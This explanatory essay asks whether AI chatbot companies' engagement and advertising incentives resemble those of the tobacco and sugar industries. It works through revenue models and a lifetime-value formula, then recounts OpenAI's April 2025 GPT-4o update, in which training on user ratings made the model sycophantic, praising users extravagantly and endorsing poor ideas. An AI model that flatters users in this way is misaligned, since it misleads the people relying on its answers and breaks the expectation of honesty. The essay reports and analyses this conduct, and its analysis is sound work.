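# Whether the AI industry's marketing and engagement incentives resemble those of sugar and tobacco

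## The comparison and the terms it needs

Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry often compare it with the makers of cigarettes and sugary food. In its strongest form, their argument is that a company that earns more when people use its product more will design and sell it for heavy use, even where heavy use harms them. This can happen without anyone at the company intending harm, because managers only have to keep the changes that raise use and drop the ones that lower it, while customers suffer the effects of overuse.

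The AI products at issue are mostly chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude that reply in ordinary language to what a person types or says. More than a billion people now use them, four years after ChatGPT came out. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, cites Pew Research Center findings that about half of US adults use chatbots and 25% of adults use them almost daily. In Pew's 2025 survey of teenagers, the figures were 64% and 28%.

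### Cigarettes and sugar as products

A cigarette is cheap, lasts a few minutes and delivers nicotine, an addictive drug, so a smoker who finishes one pack soon buys another. Tobacco executives knew for decades that smoking caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive, and they hid this from the public, as the industry's own documents show (Chartres, Apollonio, Bero and colleagues, 2026, *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*). In the 1990s almost every US state sued the tobacco companies. The settlements cost the companies hundreds of billions of dollars and changed how they could sell cigarettes (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

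Sugar differs from tobacco in that people need food, and a little sugar does most of them no harm. Companies sell much of it in ultra-processed food, which is industrially formulated with additives that home cooks do not use. According to Chartres and colleagues, such products make up about 60% of the food Americans buy.

Between 1960 and 2010, the cigarette makers R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris also sold sugary food and drinks, owning Nabisco, Del Monte and Kraft–General Foods at various times. Reynolds bought the maker of Hawaiian Punch in 1963, when the drink was a cocktail mixer, and within a few years was selling it to children with a cartoon mascot. Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985, moved tobacco executives into it and brought out 36 child-tested flavours of Kool-Aid. The companies thus applied their selling methods to products without nicotine, so the comparison with chatbots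 does not depend on whether a chatbot acts on the brain like a drug.

### Who makes the comparison, and who limits it

Public-health researchers mostly came to AI through their work on social media. In October 2026, a group of them published a series in *The Lancet* on digital media in general. They said that technology giants were using the "tobacco industry playbook" to resist regulation, as Almeida (2026) reported in *Beyond screen time*, and argued that willpower alone would not protect children from platforms designed for commercial ends. Belli (2026) extends the criticism of social media to chatbots in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, sees the same sequence in both: people sign up in large numbers, parents and researchers worry, and the companies ask everyone to trust the companies' own research.

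Plaintiffs have taken the same approach. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. In its complaint, it calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for users' suicides and for playing a part in mass shootings. Stan, a journalist, described this and similar suits as a possible "Big Tobacco moment" for AI. The phrase came from Senator Ed Markey, who used it about social media after a verdict against Meta. Comparisons to sugar are rarer. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, a Stanford researcher who led a study of people who confide in AI companions, called such companionship a social snack, "if not downright junk food".

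Critics typically argue, as the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest does in *We've been here before!* (2026), that companies have many times "lied to us to sell us products" and that AI companies are doing it now. People who see limits to the comparison tend to accept part of it. A researcher on AI addiction wrote in Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) that "AI is not tobacco, of course, but there may be parallels to be studied."

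Much of the comparison with tobacco concerns politics rather than how often people use an app. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research by Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon that found 27 patterns of "corporate capture", the process by which regulators come to act in a company's interest, in news coverage of large AI events. The researchers likened the methods to those of Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil. They may well be right, but similar lobbying doesn't show that AI companies profit from heavier use in the way tobacco companies do. Oil companies also lobby hard, and petrol isn't clinically addictive to motorists. Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, objects to playbook comparisons in general, and one chapter of Snowdon (2025), *The Playbook*,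 calls the idea "a model with no predictive power". The objection has some force against the lobbying comparison, since companies with harmless products also lobby and fund research. It has less force against a claim about what a company earns from an extra hour of use, which one can check against accounts and design decisions.

### Words for use and overuse

Writers on this subject use several words loosely. JCOTS, for instance, lists "emotional dependency or addiction" as a single harm, but emotional dependency and addiction differ from each other and from heavy use alone.

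Engagement means how often, how long and how regularly people use a product. A single engagement figure can mislead, because someone who looks at a weather app for ten seconds every morning uses it regularly but for very little time. Engagement optimisation means choosing product changes because they raise measured engagement. Retention is the share of users who are still using the product after a given time. If 100 people join a gym on 1 January and 40 still go on 1 July, six-month retention is 40%. High engagement or retention is not evidence of harm, since people also use harmless products such as toothbrushes every day for life.

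Dependence is use that a person finds hard to reduce and that continues despite the harm it does them. A man who has tried four times to stop reading his phone in bed, and is tired at work because he still does it, shows some dependence. Addiction is dependence severe enough to meet clinical criteria. A gambler who has tried to stop, lies to his family about his losses and borrows money to keep betting may well meet the criteria for gambling disorder, which psychiatrists diagnose even though it doesn't involve a drug.

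No diagnostic manual yet lists an addiction to chatbots. The researcher writing in Claims Journal reports strong evidence that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or video) has addictive properties, but acknowledges that other researchers prefer the term "problematic use". *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a 2026 psychiatric paper, lists features that chatbots share with established behavioural addictions: they are always available, they give quick and personal feedback, and they carry little risk of rejection or embarrassment. These similarities are a reason to look for addiction but don't establish it, since search engines are also quick, private and always available.

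The last term, internality, comes from economics and means a cost that people impose on their future selves and do not fully weigh when they choose. For example, a viewer who watches one more episode at midnight may give too little weight to how tired they will be when they get up at six. The better-known term is externality, which *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) defines as a cost or benefit to a third party who never chose it, such as the environmental damage from producing tobacco and fossil fuels. The distinction matters because the usual defence of a popular product is that customers chose it. With chatbots, much of the alleged harm falls on the user, so to answer that defence a critic must show that users misjudge the cost, not just that it exists.

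### Three meanings of "advertising strategy"

Someone who asks whether AI companies advertise like tobacco companies may mean advertisements for the product, advertisements shown inside it, or the companies' public statements about its dangers.

Product advertising persuades people to start or keep using a product. Examples include the Marlboro Man and the promise that a companion app will be a friend who is always there. AI companies are easiest to compare with cigarette and soft-drink makers in this respect, because they all need new customers and have to advertise to them.

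In-chat advertising means showing people other companies' advertisements while they use a chatbot. Cigarettes have no equivalent. The precedent is social media, where targeted advertising reshaped Google's and Facebook's services to maximise engagement, according to Deakin University's *Why ads in AI were always likely* (2026). That article responded to OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it would keep them separate from the answers. Part of the worry is that, without restrictions on content, advertisements could promote harmful products, for example by offering alcohol delivery to a user who asks how to wind down after a stressful day.

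A risk statement is what a company tells the public about the dangers of its product. Cigarette makers denied the dangers of smoking. Some AI executives often talk about the dangers of AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has named cigarette companies as the example to avoid.

The comparison with sugar and tobacco has a different answer for product advertising, in-chat advertising and risk statements. Product advertising affects how many people start using a chatbot, in-chat advertising changes how much the company earns from each additional minute of use, and risk statements affect what users know when they decide. A company can advertise its chatbot widely without showing ads in the chat. It can also warn prominently about AI in general while telling customers little about late-night conversations with its own product.

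In *Youth washing as a corporate social responsibility tactic of health-harming industries*, Witchalls, Pitt and colleagues (2026) count sponsorship, public relations, lobbying and charitable donations as marketing. They describe alcohol and fossil-fuel companies that fund school programmes and junior sports clubs.

### What counts as a harmful industry

Researchers who study how companies affect health call their subject the commercial determinants of health. Gilmore and colleagues define these as "the systems, practices and pathways through which commercial actors drive health and equity". The World Health Organization (WHO) has a plainer definition, quoted in *Commercial Determinants of Health* (Wilcock, Hopkin and colleagues, 2026), of private-sector activities that affect health "directly or indirectly, positively or negatively". Both definitions include companies that improve health,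 such as vaccine makers. *Artificial intelligence as a new commercial determinant of health* (Bavli, Lexchin and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) applies the term to AI, but the term alone does not liken AI companies to tobacco companies such as Philip Morris. WHO's *The digital choices shaping our children’s health* similarly describes digital environments, including generative AI, as powerful determinants of health.

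Researchers in the field call the industries that worry them most "unhealthy commodity industries". This much narrower term covers industries whose primary product causes significant health damage. The shortest lists contain tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food; longer ones add gambling, fossil fuels, breast-milk substitutes, palm oil, cars and mining. Gilmore and colleagues attribute 19 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths, to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels together.

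The food figures in such totals are uncertain. Chartres and colleagues attribute 2.3 million deaths a year to ultra-processed food and 7.2 million to tobacco, while Gilmore and colleagues cite 11 million for unhealthy diets as a whole. There is no comparable estimate for chatbots. JCOTS found little evidence of population-wide harm, but it did find documented individual cases and a growing number of correlational studies. On present evidence, chatbots do not meet the narrow definition, though that could change.

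Social media is a closer comparison. Gilmore and colleagues mention it among industries whose products people often see as benign but which still do avoidable harm. Leão (2025), in *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities*, explains that the platforms' profit depends on engagement and sponsors, and that emotional and divisive posts get more engagement, so the companies have a financial reason to leave such posts up regardless of their effects on health. The platforms also carry marketing for alcohol, tobacco and food companies. A chatbot company that earns money from engagement and sells advertising space would share both features.

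The comparison also depends on how much good the product does. The UK's Association of Directors of Public Health (ADPH, 2026) proposes a sliding scale of harm, on which the tobacco industry profits solely from harm while the food industry also supplies things people need. Chatbots help people with homework, advice and access to information, so in this respect they are closer to food than to cigarettes, and sugar is the better comparison.

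### General assistants, companion apps and workplace tools

AI companies' incentives differ considerably from product to product. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, handles a broad range of tasks. Its users often come with a question and are content to leave once they have a good answer, so a short visit can serve both the user and the company, as long as the company doesn't earn more from a long one.

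A companion app, such as Character.AI or Replika, is a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Users come for the conversation itself, so no finished task ends the visit. The revenue claim should therefore apply most strongly to these apps.

Employers usually pay for workplace tools, such as coding assistants and document software. They want finished work and have no interest in staff chatting for longer than they need to. The other two kinds lack this check on engagement for its own sake, although a workplace supplier who charges by volume still gains from more use.

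These categories overlap, and JCOTS argues that lawmakers should not separate companion apps from chatbots that people happen to use for company. In a 2025 British survey of teenagers that the commission cites, 78% named ChatGPT as their preferred "companion". The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support use a product marketed for companionship. One six-month study used the term "relational drift" for conversations that began with a task and became intimate.

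These are good reasons not to base a safety law on a product's label, but weaker reasons to ignore the label when asking how a company makes money. The products also behave differently. In a study of responses to adolescents' mental-health emergencies, which JCOTS also cites, general assistants answered appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion apps.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 paper, suggests that routine use at work could make long sessions feel normal and make people readier to turn to a chatbot about their health or feelings. This is still a hypothesis. The paper also cites a survey of 1,488 full-time US corporate workers, of whom 14% reported "AI brain fry", a mental fatigue from prolonged use or supervision of AI. Fatigue is a harm of heavy use, but people worn out by a tool their employer bought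 are not obviously dependent on it.

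## How revenue grows with use

A tobacco company earns a little more with each cigarette a customer smokes, but a chatbot company may make or lose money on another hour of use, depending mostly on how the user pays.

### Cigarettes and soft drinks

Altria, which makes Marlboro for the US market, reported an operating profit of about $10.7 billion from cigarettes and cigars in 2023, and sold roughly 76 billion cigarettes. Cigars are a small part of the business, so the company made about 14 cents on each cigarette, or $2.80 a pack. At that rate, a smoker who goes from 10 a day to 20 adds $510 a year in profit. Customers who find it hard to stop buy often and also accept price rises. Altria sold about a tenth fewer cigarettes than in 2022 but made almost the same profit, because it raised its prices and most smokers kept buying.

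Altria makes about as much profit from one cigarette as Coca-Cola makes from six or seven cans. Coca-Cola made a profit of about $11.3 billion in 2023 on some 800 billion eight-ounce servings, which comes to 1.4 cents a serving, or about 2 cents a can. A customer who drinks an extra can every day for a year therefore earns the company around $8. Bottlers and shops also profit from each can, so the drinks trade as a whole earns more than this.

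Both industries rely on heavy users, but tobacco relies on them much more. In a 2016 national survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 76% of adult smokers smoked every day, and they averaged 14 cigarettes a day. Even if the other 24% averaged three a day, which is probably too high, daily smokers would have smoked about 94% of all the cigarettes.

About half of Americans drank no sugary drinks on a given day in 2005 to 2008, according to the CDC, while the top 5% got at least 567 calories from them, more than four cans of cola. The average was about 140 calories, so that 5% accounted for at least a fifth of the total. The survey covered single days, and some of those people may have drunk more than usual that day, so habitual drinking is probably less concentrated. Both surveys are old, and Americans now smoke less and drink less soda.

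### Subscriptions, payment per use and free access

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, business products, charges for each use by other companies' software, and advertising to free ChatGPT users.

A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however many questions they ask. Each answer costs the company money to compute, so within any one month it profits most from subscribers who rarely use the product, as a gym does from members who rarely come. A cigarette maker has no such customers, because people buy cigarettes only while they smoke.

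Subscriptions come with usage limits. When OpenAI corrected a billing mistake in November 2026, it told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster on GPT-6.2 Sol. Heavy users of these models may have to buy credits or move to a more expensive plan, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Extra use by these subscribers therefore increases revenue in steps.

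Charging per use is the pricing method closest to selling cigarettes. Customers pay for the amount of work the model does, and every request brings a margin as long as the price exceeds the computing cost. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market listing papers that many of its customers pay this way. Anthropic's sales also depend heavily on its largest customers. Five supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly 2,000 pay $1 million or more a year.

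These heavy users are companies, though, and companies check their bills. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August 2026 that business customers had moved on from "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff run up open-ended AI bills, and were now looking at what they got for the money. OpenAI responded with price cuts and a more efficient model, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Smokers' purchases get no such review. The check is also weaker where the paying business makes a companion app, because the model's supplier earns more whenever the app's users talk for longer.

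People who use a chatbot for free bring in no revenue by themselves, and each answer they get costs the company money. Simon, a researcher at Oxford's Reuters Institute, points out in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* that most people don't pay for a chatbot and many probably never will. Simon says advertising is appealing because a technology company that has already captured its users can make money from them at negligible extra cost. This reasoning fits social networks better than chatbots, which need new computation for each reply.

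In-chat advertising loosely ties revenue to the time free users spend chatting. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so OpenAI's revenue depends on whether people act on the advertisements as well as on how long they stay. A user may click on several advertisements in an hour spent choosing a washing machine but on none in an hour spent talking about a divorce.

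### What a subscriber is worth

A short formula covers all of these cases. Let S be the monthly subscription, a the advertising revenue from an hour of use, c the computing cost of an hour, and h the number of hours a person uses the product in a month. The company's monthly profit on that person, before it pays for research, staff and other overheads, is:

S + (a − c)h

Let r be retention from one month to the next. Out of 100 new users, 100 pay in the first month, 100r in the second, 100r² in the third, and so on. The sum 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r), which is the average number of months a user stays. Lifetime value, the total profit the company expects from a user before they leave, is therefore:

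(S + (a − c)h) / (1 − r)

This formula assumes that retention is the same every month and that a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar today. Neither is quite true, and retention in particular varies because products usually lose a lot of people in the first few weeks. But the formula is accurate enough to show the direction of the incentive.

In an example with invented numbers, a subscriber pays $20 a month, sees no advertisements and uses the chatbot for 20 hours a month. Each hour costs the company 10 cents in computing, so the monthly profit is $18. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and is worth $180. If the company makes the chatbot more absorbing and the same person doubles their use to 40 hours, but retention doesn't change, the monthly profit drops to $16 and the lifetime value falls by $20 to $160.

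But if people who use the product for 40 hours are also less likely to cancel, and retention rises to 93%, the average stay becomes a little over 14 months and the lifetime value rises to about $229. At 40 hours, lifetime value exceeds the original $180 once retention passes about 91.1%, so doubling everyone's use is worthwhile for the company if it keeps roughly one more subscriber in a hundred from leaving each month. A small increase in hours raises lifetime value when the gain in retention per extra hour, multiplied by the lifetime value, is larger than c − a. In this example, an extra hour a month has to raise retention by only about 0.06 percentage points.

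So without advertising, and below the usage limits, a subscription company gains from heavy use only if it improves retention. The most valuable customers are those who stay loyal while using the chatbot very little. Someone who uses it for 10 hours a month and stays at the 93% rate is worth $271, more than any of the heavier users above. A company can keep such customers by answering their questions quickly and well.

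A company can also increase revenue by making people feel that they can't do without the product, and this counts the same in the formula. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had become emotionally attached to it objected strongly, and OpenAI brought it back for paying users. This suggests that some people will pay to keep a particular chatbot, much as smokers pay more for the same cigarettes, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI restored the model for the revenue.

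It is hard to tell from a company's ordinary records how strongly hours of use affect retention. People who like a product tend to use it more and also to keep it, so hours and retention would rise together even if the extra use caused nobody to stay.

### Free users and the price of computing

For a free user S is zero, so the company makes money only if an hour of advertising earns more than an hour of computing costs. Suppose first that advertisements bring in 5 cents an hour and computing still costs 10. A free user who spends 20 hours a month loses the company $1 a month, or $10 over their lifetime at 90% retention. The loss grows if the user spends more hours a month or stays longer.

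A company may still want to keep free users it loses money on, because some of them will subscribe. If a free user has a 1% chance each month of becoming a subscriber worth $180, that chance is worth $1.80 a month, which more than covers the $1 loss. Such a company wants free users to come often enough to see why a subscription might be worth buying, but has little reason to keep them talking all evening.

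Now suppose that advertisements bring in 15 cents an hour. The same user earns the company $1 a month and is worth $10. At 40 hours, the user is worth $20 if retention stays the same and about $29 if it rises to 93%. Heavier use and longer retention both add to profit, as they do with cigarettes.

| Illustrative user (computing at 10 cents an hour) | Hours a month | Monthly retention | Monthly profit | Lifetime value |
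|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber, no advertisements | 20 | 90% | $18 | $180 |
| Subscriber, no advertisements | 40 | 90% | $16 | $160 |
| Subscriber, no advertisements | 40 | 93% | $16 | $229 |
| Free user, advertisements earn 5 cents an hour | 20 | 90% | −$1 | −$10 |
| Free user, advertisements earn 5 cents an hour | 40 | 93% | −$2 | −$29 |
| Free user, advertisements earn 15 cents an hour | 20 | 90% | $1 | $10 |
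| Free user, advertisements earn 15 cents an hour | 40 | 93% | $2 | $29 |

At a margin of 5 cents an hour, a free user would have to spend 360 hours a month with the chatbot, or 12 hours a day, to match the $18 that the light subscriber brings in. A company with these numbers would push hard for upgrades and treat advertising as a sideline.

Falling computing costs can make an unprofitable free user profitable without any change in the advertising. TNW reported that Friar told shareholders in August that OpenAI's newest model was 54% more efficient on agentic coding tasks, in which the model works through a job by itself. Ordinary conversation may not have become cheaper at the same rate, but in the example the cost only has to halve for the company to break even. If an hour of chat cost 2.5 cents instead of 10, the company would earn 50 cents a month from the free user whose advertisements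 bring in 5 cents an hour, instead of losing $1.

New models can also raise the cost of an hour of use, because companies keep releasing larger ones that do more work on each question. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that total spending is growing fourfold a year. A company that wanted to make money from free users could give them an older or smaller model, and many of them might not mind for ordinary conversation.

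Long-term contracts also affect what an extra hour of use costs a company. Anthropic has committed to $637 billion of computing, and Fried notes that its contracts include minimum payments however much of the capacity it uses. A company that has to pay for the machines anyway saves little by turning a user away, so it has reason to fill idle capacity with almost any use that brings in money. When the machines are full, it has reason to limit free use, because a free user's long conversation takes up computing that it could have sold to a business.

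### What AI companies earn now

ChatGPT's advertising revenue is small but growing quickly. In August 2026 it was coming in at an annual rate of $1 billion, up from $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI was earning roughly $1 a year per user from advertising. The figure must have been higher for users who actually saw ads, since OpenAI shows them only on the free and cheaper plans and had not yet introduced them everywhere.

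Friar has since put annualized ad revenue higher, at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) warns that a shopping peak may not last. Even at the peak, that rate came to less than $3 per weekly user.

Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, when some 3.35 billion people used at least one of its apps each day, or about $48 a person. Counting weekly users instead would lower Meta's figure a little, but the gap would still be very large. Facebook in 2011, the year before its stock-market listing, may be a fairer comparison. It earned a little over $3 billion from advertising with 845 million monthly users, or just under $4 each. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, believes OpenAI is hoping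 for something like Google's rise, but doesn't think history is simply repeating itself.

Applying the formula to this gap requires a guess at how long people use each product. If the average ChatGPT user spent five hours a month with it, $1 a year would be 1.7 cents an hour. If the average Meta user spent an hour a day on its apps, $48 a year would be about 13 cents an hour. On these guesses, ChatGPT's advertising in August would have covered its computing only if an hour of use cost less than two cents to run, while advertising at Meta's rate would have covered the 10 cents in the example and left a profit.

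Subscriptions bring in far more than advertising. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Friar said the company entered the year with a 60–40 split between consumers and businesses. If that split held, consumer revenue was about $3.4 billion for the quarter. Nearly all of it came from subscriptions, because advertising at March's rate would have brought in only about $25 million. By August, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $40 billion, and businesses supplied more than half. Consumer revenue was therefore somewhat below $20 billion a year, including about $1 billion from advertising.

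The business share has probably grown since. OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion in the third quarter, and its sales to businesses doubled from the second, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). If businesses supplied 40% to 50% of the second quarter's $6.7 billion, they supplied about 54% to 67% of the third quarter's revenue. Consumer revenue also grew, by more in that quarter than in all of 2025, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

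OpenAI's accounts may understate how much businesses spend on its models. When a customer spends $100 on AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue, whereas OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. This is why some reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion when the figure was $50 billion by its own accounting (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Anthropic depends even more on business customers, and nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

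For the largest AI companies, most of the revenue that rises directly with use comes from employers and software developers, who have their own reasons to avoid waste. Consumers mostly pay flat fees. Advertising to free users, the part of the business most like Facebook's, made up about 2.5% of OpenAI's run rate in August and perhaps 4% to 6% by the end of November. This weakens the comparison with tobacco for now, but that may soon change. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue, which gives it a strong reason to earn more from the great majority of users who pay nothing.

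Companion apps are a tiny market by comparison. Claypool, of the consumer group Public Citizen, cites the research firm Appfigures, which counted at least 337 such products earning revenue and projected that they would bring in more than $120 million in 2025. Character.AI users spend as much as 93 minutes a day on the app on average, 18 minutes more than TikTok users spend on TikTok. That is about 46.5 hours a month, which would cost $4.65 a user at 10 cents an hour. Such an app therefore needs cheap models, paying subscribers or advertisements to stay in business.

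Claypool argues that the "attention economy" gives these businesses an incentive to maximise how many people use their products, how long they spend and how much personal information they reveal. On the formula above, the argument about time holds only if advertising covers the cost of computing or if longer conversations keep people subscribed. Longer conversations seem quite likely to keep people subscribed to companion apps, because customers pay for the conversation. Replika's internal research, described in a Harvard Business School case study that Claypool cites, found that heavy users tended to be people struggling with their physical or mental health, some of them after a divorce or the loss of a job. If these users also kept paying longest, Replika's revenue depended on customers with unusually few other sources of support.

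## How the products are designed to be used more

Cigarette and food companies use laboratories and taste tests to learn how to make customers want more, and some of their designers have said so openly. A chatbot company can get a similar result without planning it by training a model on users' ratings and releasing whichever version brings the most people back.

### Five features of cigarettes and processed food

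*From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt, 2026) finds five design features in both products: a controlled dose of the rewarding ingredient, fast delivery, sensory appeal, availability everywhere, and reformulations that only look healthier.

Most cigarettes contain between 1% and 2% nicotine by weight. With much less, smokers might not feel the effect, and with much more they would feel dizzy or sick, so manufacturers breed and blend tobacco to stay within that range. Sugar content varies more, from about 10% of a soft drink to 99% of a boiled sweet. Food companies have still looked for the best level of sugar for each product, and developed children's breakfast foods around children's taste for much sweeter food, according to *Shared Concerns and Opportunity for Joint Action in Creating a Food Environment*.

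Cigarette makers treat tobacco with ammonia to deliver nicotine faster, turning it into a form that the lungs probably absorb more easily. Food manufacturers remove the fibre and water that slow digestion. Speed seems to matter a great deal, since very few people become addicted to nicotine patches, which often contain more nicotine than a cigarette but release it slowly and without the taste or ritual of smoking.

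Menthol adds sensory appeal to cigarettes by making smoke less harsh, which lets smokers inhale more deeply. Two flavour designers from the company Givaudan told *60 Minutes* that they avoid flavours that linger because people eat less when a flavour lingers. When the interviewer asked whether they were trying to create an addictive taste, one of them said that "addictive" was "a good word".

Additives that hold moisture keep cigarettes fresh for months in vending machines and petrol stations, and some are also used in packaged food. A Coca-Cola executive said the company's goal was to keep Coke "within arm's reach of desire". Cigarette companies also sold versions that looked healthier, first with filters and later as "light" brands, but smokers compensated by puffing harder or more often. Gearhardt and colleagues compare these cigarettes with protein-enriched snacks, which still seem to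 make people overeat.

Some of this expertise passed directly from tobacco to food when Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds bought food companies. In 1988 Philip Morris launched Lunchables, a boxed lunch for children. Laura Schmidt, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, found that the company developed it using both its knowledge of cigarette design and flavour and psychological research on children's wish for independence and play (reported in Cullinan, 2026, *Big Tobacco Engineered Ultra-Processed Food, Creating Harmful and Addictive Products*).

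Gearhardt and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not review the evidence systematically, so one would expect their examples to fit their argument. Gearhardt has also advised law firms on ultra-processed food, according to a disclosure in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy*. The case on food is more disputed than that on tobacco. *Ultraprocessed Foods and Obesity Risk* discusses whether manufacturers add sugar, fat and salt to make people eat more or because customers want them, and cites evidence that people come to like the level of salt they are used to.

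These explanations are hard to separate because manufacturers test recipes on customers and keep the ones customers like. *The Purpose of Food Processing and Ultra-Processed Food* says manufacturers' biggest worry about a healthier recipe is that customers will enjoy it less and buy from a competitor. Chatbot companies have the same worry.

### From user ratings to a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The model then answers many prompts, the company scores the answers, and further training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The last signal makes this partly preference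 training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly.

The weight given to each signal can decide whether training favours frank or flattering answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a bad business plan, and the company scores answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how much users like them. A frank answer gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for liking, while a flattering one gets 4 and 9. If accuracy makes up 70% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.8 to 5.5. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.6. Below about 44%, training pushes the model towards flattery, even if nobody asked for it and accuracy still counts for a lot.

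Some of the ratings come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. ChatGPT also shows people two answers and asks which they prefer. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that it did this millions of times a day, and that OpenAI relied heavily on the results to train GPT-4o, released in 2024. Early versions trained this way did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model, and engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

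OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and patterns of use with everyone else's. With a million people on each version, about half of whom return on a given day, a company can reliably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the return rate. No employee could notice so small a change by talking to the model, but small gains add up if the company picks the version with the higher return rate at every update. Even a one-point rise in monthly retention, from 90% to 91%, increases the lifetime value of the $20 subscriber in the earlier example from $180 to $200.

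Users may return more often because a model is more useful or because it is more flattering, and the return rate alone doesn't show which. Someone at the company has to find out by other means and be willing to reject a more flattering version even if users appear to like it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

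That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees.

HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone talks to the model and judges its behavior. The team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process that could have settled the matter, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day.

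Users complained almost immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI admitted that it had put positive user results ahead of its testers' doubts, which it described as "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let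 concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results were good.

The restored version, called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because returning to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

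This is good evidence that optimising for engagement can favour flattery without anyone intending it. It also shows that users will reject flattery when it is extreme enough to notice. They were much less likely to reject GG's milder flattery. GG had been ChatGPT's default for about a month before HH and became the default again afterwards.

### Newer models and "Code Orange"

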